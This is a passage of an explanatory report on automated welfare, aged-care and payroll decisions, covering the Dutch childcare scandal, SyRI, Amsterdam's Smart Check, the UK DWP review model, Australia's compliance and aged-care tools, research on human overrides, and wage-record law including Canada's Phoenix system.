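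A second parliamentary report, in 2024, divided the blame in much the same way. It also found that several government services had registered nationality as a risk factor and warned that the patterns behind the scandal still existed. Dutch News also reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, although it's hard to know how many of those families would have stayed together without the debts.

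Amnesty International focuses its report on the model and argues that its use amounted to racial profiling. It recommends banning nationality and ethnicity data from risk scoring in law enforcement, and banning self-learning algorithms from public decisions that have legal effects or a major impact on people. But it also calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to it. So the three reports disagree less about the facts than their differences in emphasis suggest.

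The order of events supports the view that the repayment rule caused most of the financial damage. Officials adopted it in 2009, four years before the model came into use, and parents at an agency called De Appelbloesem were already facing large debts because of it. The CAF 11 families came under suspicion because they were clients of an agency. These parents would still have lost their money if the government had scrapped only the model. With the model but without the all-or-nothing rule, a parent selected for a check would typically have faced a delay and perhaps a small bill. Foreign parents would still have faced more checks than Dutch ones, which is a serious wrong even when nobody ends up in debt.

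A more accurate model could even have made the debts worse. Suppose staff check 1,000 files and find the €100 fault in 100 of them. Under the all-or-nothing rule they demand €1 million from those 100 families, while a proportionate rule would recover only about €9,100. If a better model helps staff choose which 1,000 files to check, and they find the fault in 400, they demand €4 million from 400 families, compared with about €36,000 under the proportionate rule.

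### SyRI and secret risk models

Dutch authorities also had SyRI, a risk-scoring system separate from the childcare model. It let tax, welfare and police bodies and some municipalities combine their records to look for fraud. A government-funded bureau replaced names with codes, compared the data with a set of risk indicators and then restored the identities of the people who matched. The social affairs ministry examined those cases further.

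The government kept the indicators secret, apart from a few examples. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes one example, a sharp rise in somebody's bank balance within a year, which the government took as a sign of hidden assets. An inheritance would also cause such a rise. The government argued that publishing the details would help fraudsters avoid detection, which may be true of some indicators, but it withheld the details from the judges too.

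Six organisations, including a large trade union confederation, sued the state. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology to do so. However, the law let the authorities combine 17 categories of data, and the court found that the law did not fairly balance fraud detection against privacy.

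Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that the judgment's immediate effects were limited, because the court dealt with the circumstances of one system and said little about automated fraud detection in general. A government could respond by publishing its indicators and collecting less data. That would make a score easier to challenge but would not change what officials do to a person once they find that a receipt is missing.

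### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to build a model without these faults. In 2025, journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the project, called Smart Check, which was meant to identify welfare applications that deserved a closer look before the city paid anything. The city chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, and left out nationality, gender and age. It also consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, and the council opposed the plan.

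The first version still wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, even though it had no data on nationality. Other details can indicate nationality, and the model was trained on caseworkers' past investigations, which may have been biased. The developers gave some past cases more weight and others less, which greatly reduced the difference in tests.

The city then tried the model on real applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

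One failed pilot does not prove that a fair and useful model is impossible. Past investigations are poor training data because they include only the cases caseworkers chose to examine, and a random sample of applications might have worked better. But Amsterdam took far more care than most agencies, and its corrections still failed on new applicants. Running a trial and publishing the disappointing results was probably the most useful part of the project.

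### Britain's test on Universal Credit

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that selects claims for review in Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (2026) reported in November that staff will make all decisions, while researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

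These Targeted Case Reviews check whether people are getting too much or too little, according to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. The DWP has already used automation and data matching to choose cases, as CPAG's *DWP's Targeted Case Review* explains, and reviewed more than a million claims between 2022 and March 2025. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20 percent of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, while the department had assumed about 30 percent.

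The best argument for a better model is that it would subject fewer people to pointless reviews. Finding 200,000 incorrect claims takes a million reviews at a 20 percent success rate but about 667,000 at 30 percent, which would spare some 333,000 people. For some of them, that would matter a great deal. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a claimant whom the department reviewed repeatedly although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts.

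But the department may not use the improvement that way. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) sets out a plan for nearly 6,000 reviewers and savings of £13.6 billion by March 2030. That savings target gives managers more reason to find extra errors than to do fewer reviews.

The DWP's experience with an earlier model is not very encouraging. Since 2021, the model has scored requests for advances, which are early payments to new claimants. In a letter to the Public Accounts Committee, the department estimated that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after a review. The department paid out £0.8 billion in advances in 2024–25 alone, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*. It says wider improvements to its controls have indirectly prevented much more fraud.

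Evidence about the fairness of the advances model is mixed. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained internal documents that it says show consistent, statistically significant bias. Its *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* lists disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness across this model and several pilots. A disparity in referrals can reflect a real difference in error rates, so these results alone don't show how many people the model flagged wrongly. The department says it weighs the disparities against the scale of the fraud, the safeguards and any delay to claimants. The IMA, a watchdog for EU citizens' rights, looked into possible nationality discrimination and closed the matter with no further action (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

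In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the results differed between groups. The department gave no figures and replied that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That answer does not rule out a model that selects claims for staff to review, after which staff may refer some of them to investigators.

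The assurance that staff will make the decisions is important, but Dutch staff also made the decisions after their model had chosen the files. Claimants need to know whether they could lose one month's payment or the whole award if they can't find a bank statement that a reviewer asks for. To show that its model works, the department would have to compare the claims the model selects with a random sample and publish the rate of needless reviews for each group.

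## Systems that staff cannot or do not overrule

The DWP's promise that staff will make every decision protects claimants only if staff can depart from the software's result, and sometimes do. That safeguard can fail in three ways:

- The law gives officials a discretion, but the software has no step for it.
- The rules forbid staff to change the result, even when they think it is wrong.
- Staff may change the result but rarely do, or they change the wrong ones.

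### A discretion the software left out

Australians on unemployment benefit must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, sets the penalties for people who don't. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how it works. Contracted employment-service providers record a demerit when someone misses a task without a valid reason. After five demerits, a person whom officials judge capable of the tasks enters the "penalty zone". The first failure there costs one week's payment, the second costs two weeks', and the third cancels the benefit. The person then gets nothing for at least four weeks and must reapply.

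Until April 2022, the law said that officials "must" impose the penalty if someone had persistently failed to complete tasks without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to ask whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, whether cancellation was appropriate. The notes to the bill gave the example of somebody who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. That person may have no reasonable excuse, but losing a month's income would be very harsh.

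Nobody changed the software after the law changed. When an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, the program still cancelled the payment immediately. Officials didn't consider the new question either, so nobody made the decision that the law now required, even though a person took part in every case.

Between April 2022 and July 2024, this process unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 964 people. Some accounts give the number as 9,642 because the footnote number 2 appears directly after "964" in the Ombudsman's text. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically after the government had paused these cancellations, because their cases fell under a different section of the law. The government did not pause cancellations under that section until September 2024.

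The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which was responsible for the policy, had intended the amendment to reflect existing practice. When Services Australia asked in April 2021 what removing "must" would mean, DEWR replied that it did not expect any processes to change. DEWR's policy staff thought its lawyers knew that cancellations were automatic. The lawyers, who had not designed the amendment to support automated decisions, thought the policy staff understood it.

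Routine testing was unlikely to catch the mistake because DEWR tested the software against its own business rules, which it had not updated. The Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had tested the software against the statute.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought the department should have acted soon after the draft arrived, and that it appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers instead of bearing it. Stopping sooner would have cost only about $53,000 a month (in Australian dollars), since the agencies were making about 37 of these cancellations a month and four weeks' benefit was worth roughly $1,450.

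### What the missing question was worth

DEWR later reviewed the cases and decided to compensate only people who would have kept their benefit if officials had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). By the department's assessment, lawful use of the discretion would have changed the result for about two-thirds of them. The true share could be higher, because reviewers also needed enough information to show that the person had suffered a loss.

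First Nations people made up 46 percent of those affected, compared with an average of 16 percent of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. An official deciding whether cancellation was appropriate would have had good reason to consider such circumstances.

Adding the question to the software would only partly solve the problem, because officials often lacked the facts to answer it. Providers' notes were often minimal and generic. Between July and September 2024, 61 percent of findings that a person was not capable of meeting the requirements relied on newly disclosed information. In the examples the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined, the outcome depended most on whether people could argue their own case and were willing to tell a stranger about their lives.

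The Ombudsman also found the compensation process unfair. People who disputed a refusal or claimed further losses had to supply old information, even though the agencies had caused the error and then waited years to contact them.

Many more people may have lost benefits unlawfully under the section used for the 45 later cancellations. The Ombudsman did not investigate those decisions, but cited an analysis in The Guardian that put the number of illegal cancellations at more than 300,000.

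DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it. The government announced $44 million to fix the TCF, most of it for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). In August 2026 DEWR said it intended to resume some cancellations on 26 October. It was also about to publish a draft of the Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards Parliament had required in 2022.

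### An aged-care result that assessors cannot change

The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) helps determine how much government-funded care an older Australian receives at home. Assessors cannot overrule the tool's result because the law gives them no power to replace it.

An assessor visits or phones the person and records details of their health, mobility and circumstances. According to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*, the tool combines 11 established assessments, and its designers used experts' estimates of how much support different answers implied. Coded rules then turn the answers into a funding class, and a separate algorithm sets the person's priority for receiving care. When the home-care programme, Support at Home, began in November 2025, it had eight ongoing classes, worth about $11,000 to $78,000 a year. Someone placed one class too low could lose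 thousands of dollars' worth of help.

Open Forum argues that the errors in the 11 assessments compound. If each assessment were right 95 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57 percent of people. But the funding class would be wrong for fewer than the other 43 percent, because some errors are too small to change it and others cancel out. Open Forum's more serious objection is that no study has tested how well the results predict the services people later need.

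Early guidance from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing promised that assessors could override the aged care assessment tool. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that the department removed this option before the tool went live. Providers and consumer advocates learned of the change but were not consulted on it.

People with motor neurone disease, which can take away the ability to move and speak within months, had particular trouble because the tool's results repeatedly failed to reflect how urgently they needed help. In June 2026 the government created a separate priority pathway for them. This probably helps them, but not people with other illnesses that progress just as fast.

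The government later added an escalation pathway for complex cases. It lets assessors change the information they enter, but the algorithm still sets the class. This could tempt assessors to adjust the answers until the tool produces the class they think is right. The person might get suitable care, but the file would then contain inaccurate answers and no record that the assessor disagreed.

### How often is the tool wrong?

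Nobody has published a reliable figure. People made 989 requests for review in roughly the first seven months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. The monthly rate was about ten times as high, though publicity about the tool may have encouraged some people to complain.

By early June the department had closed 606 of the requests. Liao gives these outcomes:

| Outcome | Requests |
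|---|---|
| Reviewer upheld the decision | 92 |
| Reviewer changed the decision or set it aside | 132 |
| Person withdrew the request | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Not specified | 65 |

Reviewers therefore changed or set aside 59 percent of the 224 decisions that they are known to have upheld or altered. People who ask for a review usually have a reason to think the decision is wrong, so the error rate for all assessments is probably much lower, but many people with a wrong result never ask. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, gave the government more than 150 examples of incorrect results, but neither these examples nor the review figures can establish the overall error rate.

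The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not adequately explained how answers produce results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). But the investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or measure how often people got a wrong result.

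The department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Officials had also told a Senate hearing that they did not trial the algorithm before its launch. These accounts are compatible, since a department can test the questions without testing the formula that uses the answers to set funding.

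On 6 October the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a person's result.

### Consistency and a limited budget

The department argues that aged-care funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. This is reasonable, because two people with the same needs should get the same help however strict their assessors are. Allowing overrides might also favour people whose relatives know how to press for more.

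Raising some people's funding can also leave less for others. If assessors raised funding for 100 people by $10,000 a year each, the extra $1 million could otherwise have paid for about 25 people in a middle funding class worth $40,000. Those 25 might wait longer, and some might need care just as badly. Legislation on automated disability-support decisions raises the same tension between uniform rules and individual circumstances.

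But a consistent method is fair only if it measures the right thing. A tool that consistently underestimates the needs of everyone with a fast-moving illness is still unfair to them. The department could also limit differences between assessors without banning overrides, for example by requiring written reasons and a second signature for large increases.

On 2 July 2026, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The Greens sponsored it with the Coalition (the main opposition group) and independent senator David Pocock. The bill would let qualified assessors override a result if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Notices would have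 to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could seek a backdated reassessment.

The override would therefore correct only errors that underestimate a person's needs. That makes sense if giving a frail person too little help does more harm than giving somebody too much. But people whose needs the tool overestimated would keep the extra money, so total spending would tend to rise unless the government lowered the funding for each class.

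The bill had not become law by late October, when the Ombudsman found that assessors still had no power to override results. The Ombudsman recommended legislation to let officials substitute another decision if the result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation process. The government expects to open a review route in January 2027 for exceptional circumstances, and an independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

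In November a Senate committee called for immediate changes to the law to allow an override. Its interim report found that flawed scoring was delaying care and pushing people into hospitals and residential homes too early, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). Yesil Science adds, correctly, that an override would not fix the scoring. If the tool makes the same mistake about thousands of people, correcting the formula will help more of them than relying on each assessor to notice the mistake.

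### Staff who are free to disagree

Staff who can override a system may still not do so, just as involving investigators in Michigan did not prevent thousands of false fraud findings. Until 2019, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help available to them. Counsellors could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

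That rate might mean that the profiles were nearly always right. It might also mean that counsellors had too little time to question them, or feared having to justify a change to a supervisor. Researchers can't tell from an override rate which explanation applies, so they have run experiments in which they know or control the quality of the advice.

In one of the largest recent experiments, people were as likely to follow advice from an AI system that discriminated as from one designed to be fair. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study by the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from one of the two systems. Having a person make the final choice therefore did not prevent the discrimination.

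These professionals were not benefits officials. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found that people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than an equivalent one from a human expert. The three Dutch experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. Participants saw one of the two predictions alongside other evidence that should have made them doubt it. Those in the second experiment followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, but the civil servants in the third did not. The researchers suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

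Officials may also accept advice mainly when it confirms what they already think. *'Just Like I Thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found this pattern in an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers. Explaining the recommendation did not make the officers trust it more. Such officials provide little protection when they share the software's mistaken suspicion.

### Rejecting good advice

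Staff can also ignore advice that would have helped. In Switzerland, researchers built a system that predicted which training or job programme would work best for each unemployed person. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, randomly gave half the caseworkers in the pilot offices access to it and left them free to choose. The caseworkers largely ignored it. This is close to the opposite of the Polish result, although both groups worked in employment offices and could disagree with the system. The contrast may be largely because the Polish counsellors had to act to change a result already in the system, while the Swiss caseworkers could disregard a suggestion by doing nothing.

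In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90 percent of the American bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent of judges outperformed the algorithm, so a complete ban on overrides would have made their decisions less accurate.

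A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to the software. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge's decisions with and without a risk assessment. Seeing the assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and following it automatically would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge's. The two studies examined different judges and systems, so the value of an override seems to depend heavily on both.

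Staff can sometimes recognise a faulty result. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could probably do this because they had other information about the family. An adjudicator who sees only a score and a button marked "confirm" has much less information for spotting an error.

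*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments across many kinds of task, found that people and AI working together often did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Few of the experiments involved benefits decisions, and accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person, since a claimant may also need somebody to hear their explanation.

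### When an override reduces harm

Judging an override means counting the errors it creates as well as those it fixes. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people and gives 50 of them too little. Assessors, who can raise awards but not lower them, correct 25 of those errors but also wrongly raise 95 of the other 950 awards. Total errors rise from 50 to 120.

Overrides that make the system less accurate can still be worth having if they reduce the total harm. If giving someone too little is nine times as bad as giving someone too much, the original 50 shortfalls cause 450 units of harm. After the overrides, the total is 320 units, with 225 from the 25 remaining shortfalls and 95 from the 95 excessive awards.

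A fixed budget can reverse this conclusion, because an excessive award may then do as much harm as a shortfall. That would raise the total to 1,080. The override then reduces harm only if assessors wrongly raise fewer awards than the 25 they correct. This calculation isn't possible for Australia's IAT, because nobody has measured how often the tool underestimates people's needs or how well assessors can tell when it does.

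Staff may judge better if they form their own view before seeing the system's answer. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to judge whether defendants were guilty, with help from a system that was sometimes wrong. Its errors harmed their judgements more when they saw its answer first. An agency could ask assessors to record the level of care they think a person needs before the software displays a class. This would take longer, but it would show how often assessors and the software disagree, including when assessors decide not to override it.

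## Wages and leave: automated timekeeping, payroll and absence decisions

Wage calculations usually get less human attention than aged-care assessments, which get little themselves. A payroll program can calculate thousands of people's pay overnight, and its figures usually stand unless a worker notices a mistake and complains. The worker then has to rely largely on records the employer created.

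### From the time clock to the payslip

The calculation usually runs in roughly this order:

1. A time clock or phone app records when the worker arrives and leaves.
2. The program rounds those times, often to a quarter of an hour.
3. It subtracts unpaid breaks, either from recorded times or automatically.
4. It looks up the worker's classification, which determines whether overtime pay is due at all.
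5. It applies pay rules, such as a higher rate for public holidays or for hours over 40 a week.
6. It adds up the hours worked, which may decide whether the worker qualifies for leave.

An early error, such as one from rounding clock times, carries through to every later step. US federal rules let employers round to the nearest quarter of an hour if the gains and losses even out over time. In the US Supreme Court case *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946), the company always rounded in its own favour, moving each start time later and each finish time earlier. The table applies the company's method and ordinary rounding to an example set of clock times from the opinion.

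| | Time clock | Company's rule | Nearest quarter hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6:46 | 7:00 | 6:45 |
| Out for lunch | 12:14 | 12:00 | 12:15 |
| Back from lunch | 12:46 | 1:00 | 12:45 |
| Finish | 4:14 | 4:00 | 4:15 |
| Total credited | 8 h 56 min | 8 h | 9 h |

The company's rule removed 56 minutes, but the clock total wasn't necessarily right either. About 200 workers shared each clock, and they took at least eight minutes to all get past it. Paying from clock-in would have given the first person in line eight more minutes of pay than the last for the same work.

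Automatic break deductions are harder to detect because they leave no clock times to compare. Suppose Carol's café pays her $18 an hour and she works five shifts a week from 9:00 to 5:30, a total of 42.5 hours. The program subtracts 30 minutes from each shift for lunch and pays her for 40 hours. Under federal law, the café need not pay for a genuine meal break, but it must pay if she works through it. If she spends every lunch serving customers, she is missing pay for 2.5 hours of work. Those hours are beyond 40 for the week, so the café owes her time and a half for them, which is $67.50 a week, or $3,375 over 50 weeks.

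The café could instead subtract only the breaks that Carol records. If she took lunch and forgot to clock out, the café would overpay her by $13.50, and a manager who had seen her leave could correct the record the same day. Many employers prefer automatic deductions and give workers a form to cancel them. The program treats a missing form as proof that the worker rested, much as MiDAS treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud.

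The missing hours can also lead an employer to wrongly deny a worker leave. Under the federal Family and Medical Leave Act, workers at larger employers qualify for unpaid leave after 12 months on the job if they worked 1,250 hours in the past year. Someone who works 26 hours a week for 50 weeks has 1,300 hours and qualifies. If the program wrongly subtracts 2.5 hours a week, it shows only 1,175, and the employer may refuse the leave. Federal regulations require an employer without accurate records to prove that the worker fell short.

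### Proving hours without records

Carol has to show that the café underpaid her, but the café's records contain nothing about her lunches. The workers in *Mt. Clemens* had a similar problem. An appeal court dismissed their claim, partly because they offered only an estimate of their average overtime. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision because employers have a legal duty to record hours, and workers seldom keep reliable notes. The Court said that demanding exact proof from workers would "place a premium on an employer's failure to keep proper records".

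The Court set out a two-stage rule for cases where the employer's records are inaccurate or inadequate. The worker must first prove that she did some unpaid work and produce enough evidence to support a reasonable estimate of how much. The employer must then show the precise amount of work or show that the estimate is unreasonable. If it can't do either, the court may award the estimated sum.

Carol might produce order slips with her initials, time-stamped between noon and one, and a colleague might recall that she worked through lunch about four days a week. That would support an estimate of two hours a week, or $54. The café could respond with evidence that someone else had covered the counter. Without such evidence, it could not avoid paying just because nobody knows exactly how many lunches she worked through.

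The rule relaxes the proof of how much unpaid work was done, but the worker must still prove that some took place. The pottery workers failed to show that they had worked for the whole 56 minutes. They won only on time spent walking to their benches and getting ready, and Congress removed most of that gain the next year by excluding such activities from paid time. The rule about evidence survived, and in a 2020 appeal brief the U.S. Department of Labor relied on it to defend an award of overtime against Timberline, a company that had not kept reliable records of employees' hours.

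Software can make the first stage harder for workers. Torn time cards are obviously inadequate records, but Carol's café can print a tidy report showing exactly 40 hours every week, and she has to show that the report is wrong before she can rely on an estimate. A court should probably treat identical half-hour breaks on every shift as a sign that nobody measured them.

### Australia's reversed burden

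Australian law goes further. Under section 557C of the Fair Work Act, in force since September 2017, an employer that failed to keep a required record and has no reasonable excuse must disprove allegations about what it should have recorded.

| | United States, after *Mt. Clemens* | Australia, under section 557C |
|---|---|---|
| What the worker's side must establish | Some unpaid work, and a basis for estimating it | That the employer failed to keep a required record of the matter in dispute |
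| What the employer must then do | Show the precise amount, or undermine the estimate | Disprove the factual allegation |
| Who loses if neither side has evidence of the hours | The worker | The employer |

The Federal Court of Australia's *Fair Work Ombudsman v Woolworths Group Limited* (2025) applied this law to the country's two largest supermarket chains, Woolworths and Coles. The Fair Work Ombudsman, which enforces wage law, alleged that Woolworths had underpaid about 19,000 store managers and department heads, and that Coles had underpaid 8,767. Both chains paid these employees annual salaries without tracking the overtime and other extra pay they were owed under the retail award, which sets legally binding minimum conditions. Woolworths had already repaid more than A$300 million and Coles more than A$7 million, but the Ombudsman thought they owed more.

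One dispute was over whether employers could average salaries across pay periods. Suppose a manager's salary is $3,000 a fortnight, and the award requires $2,700 in a quiet fortnight but $3,300 in one before Christmas. Over the two fortnights, the salary equals the award total. Justice Nye Perram held that an employer can count the extra salary only against what it owes in the same pay period, so it can't pool payments over six months. This manager would therefore be due another $300. Robodebt involved a similar mistake, because it spread a year's earnings across fortnights that the law treated separately.

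The supermarkets also argued that the rosters and clock times in their timekeeping system were sufficient records, because somebody could work out the overtime from them. Perram assumed that somebody could, but still rejected the argument. The law requires records that an inspector can readily use and that employees can inspect, with enough detail for employees to understand how the employer calculated any extra pay. A company that stores every fingerprint scan may therefore still lack the records the law requires.

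Perram read section 557C as requiring employers without records to disprove an allegation, not just produce some contrary evidence. For example, the Ombudsman alleged that Coles had failed to pay an employee $139.34 for work on public holidays, so Coles would have to prove what work she did and what it paid her. Coles argued that it had a reasonable excuse for lacking records because it had told staff to clock in and out, but Perram rejected this because the clock data would not have been a sufficient record anyway.

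He also limited the reversal to facts, such as when somebody worked. The Ombudsman must still show that those facts amount to a breach of the law. If a record is incomplete, the burden is reversed only for the missing part. The reversal had almost no effect on the case against Woolworths, because the two sides had agreed on the sample employees' working hours, except for one woman's finishing time on one day. The system had recorded her fingerprint at 5:17 pm and again at 5:39 pm.

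Other evidence can be more reliable than the employer's data. The New Daily (2025) reported that the judge found one Coles worker's phone records a better guide to her hours than the rosters, because she had probably worked on days she was not rostered.

The judgment is also relevant to scheduling software. The award gives staff 12 hours between shifts, which they can agree to reduce to 10. Working a roster with a 10-hour gap does not count as agreement. The employer must prove that the worker knew about the 12-hour right and chose to give it up, so tapping "accept" on a shift would not be enough by itself.

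In October 2025 the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed a bakery chain's appeal in *Bakers Delight Holdings Ltd v Fair Work Ombudsman* (2025). As a result, a franchisee's missing records can help establish the franchisor's liability.

Complete records of hours would not settle every dispute. Woolworths later argued that it owed no overtime for some extra hours because the work had not been reasonably required. Neilson (2026), in *Woolworths’ overtime defence undone by lack of evidence*, reported in December that Perram had found the company's evidence about 25 employees too general. A store manager thought one woman had worked two extra hours either because of something unforeseen, such as a colleague's absence, or because she had failed to do her job, but he could not establish which.

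Small employers and public bodies, including the Federal Court, also make mistakes when applying complicated pay rules. In August 2026, the court admitted to underpaying 248 current and former casual staff (Neilson, 2026, *Federal Court admits to underpaying 248 employees*). The cause was a configuration problem in its payroll system (Carolino, 2026, *Federal Court acknowledges payroll configuration issue impacting some casual employees*). A single wrong setting can cause everyone in a category to be underpaid, and correcting it can fix the pay of everyone affected at once.

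### How sure a court must be that no overtime is due

American payroll programs calculate no overtime for workers whom the employer has classified as exempt, such as salespeople who work mainly away from the employer's premises. If the classification is wrong, these workers won't get overtime pay even when their hours are recorded perfectly, unless someone challenges the classification.

The employer has the burden of proving that an exemption applies. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how strong that proof must be. E.M.D. Sales distributes food to grocery shops around Washington. Its sales representatives worked more than 40 hours a week without overtime pay, and the company said they were exempt as outside salesmen. The trial judge found that the representatives mostly carried out sales that others had already made, and ruled for them because the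 company had not proved its case by "clear and convincing" evidence.

All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that this standard was too high. The employer only has to show that the exemption is more likely than not to apply. The workers had argued that employers control much of the evidence and that the people suing them may have low incomes. The Court replied that both points are also true of discrimination cases, which use the ordinary standard. It sent the case back without deciding whether the representatives were exempt.

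The ruling matters in close cases. An employer whose evidence makes an exemption 60 percent likely now wins, but would have lost under the stricter standard. Rice (2025) expects this to discourage many workers from challenging their classification. But the ruling mostly affects Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, the one federal appeal region that had used the stricter standard. Employers everywhere still have the burden of proof, so an employer with no evidence still loses.

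The justices left it to Congress to decide whether workers need more protection than the ordinary civil standard of proof gives them. They also said that courts may require stronger proof when the government takes "unusual coercive action", such as taking away someone's citizenship, but not for ordinary awards of money. On that reasoning, a legislature that wants stronger proof for benefit debts should write it into the statute.

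### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2016 the Canadian government introduced Phoenix, a pay system for most federal employees, and centralised the staff who process pay. Phoenix soon underpaid some employees, overpaid others and did not pay others at all.

The Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government's new pay system* describes how a change in someone's pay is processed. The employee or a manager sends a form to the pay centre by post, email or fax. The employee's department enters data in its own personnel system, which feeds Phoenix, and an adviser at the pay centre enters more. Phoenix then calculates the pay. If notice of a promotion or leave reaches only the department or only the pay centre on time, the next payment can be wrong even though the arithmetic is right.

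Changes that staff have yet to process go into a backlog.

| | April 2023 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions in the backlog | 410,270 | 233,653 |
| Of those, more than a year old | 225,739 (55%) | 155,217 (66%) |
| Employees affected | 183,946 | 133,619 |

The backlog shrank by 43 percent, but the number of people affected fell by only 27 percent, and a larger share of the remaining cases were old. About 7 percent of the cases had waited more than six years. The government had aimed to clear all cases over a year old by March 2026, but Global News reported that internal documents had already shown it would miss the target.

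The government is expanding its use of artificial intelligence to work through the backlog, according to CKOM, a Canadian radio station. It also cites a government figure that only 45 percent of cases were more than a year old in January 2026. The total number of cases had hardly changed since September, so either staff had closed about 50,000 old cases while about as many newer ones arrived, or the government and the auditor count differently. Neither figure measures how accurately AI handles the cases.

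Dayforce, the replacement for Phoenix, will cost more than C$4.2 billion, according to a preliminary estimate that omits important transition costs. The auditor warned that existing errors could carry over to the new system if staff don't clear the backlog first. The government had learned from Phoenix that it should simplify its pay rules before building a new system, but it has made slow progress and is paying for custom software to handle the existing rules.

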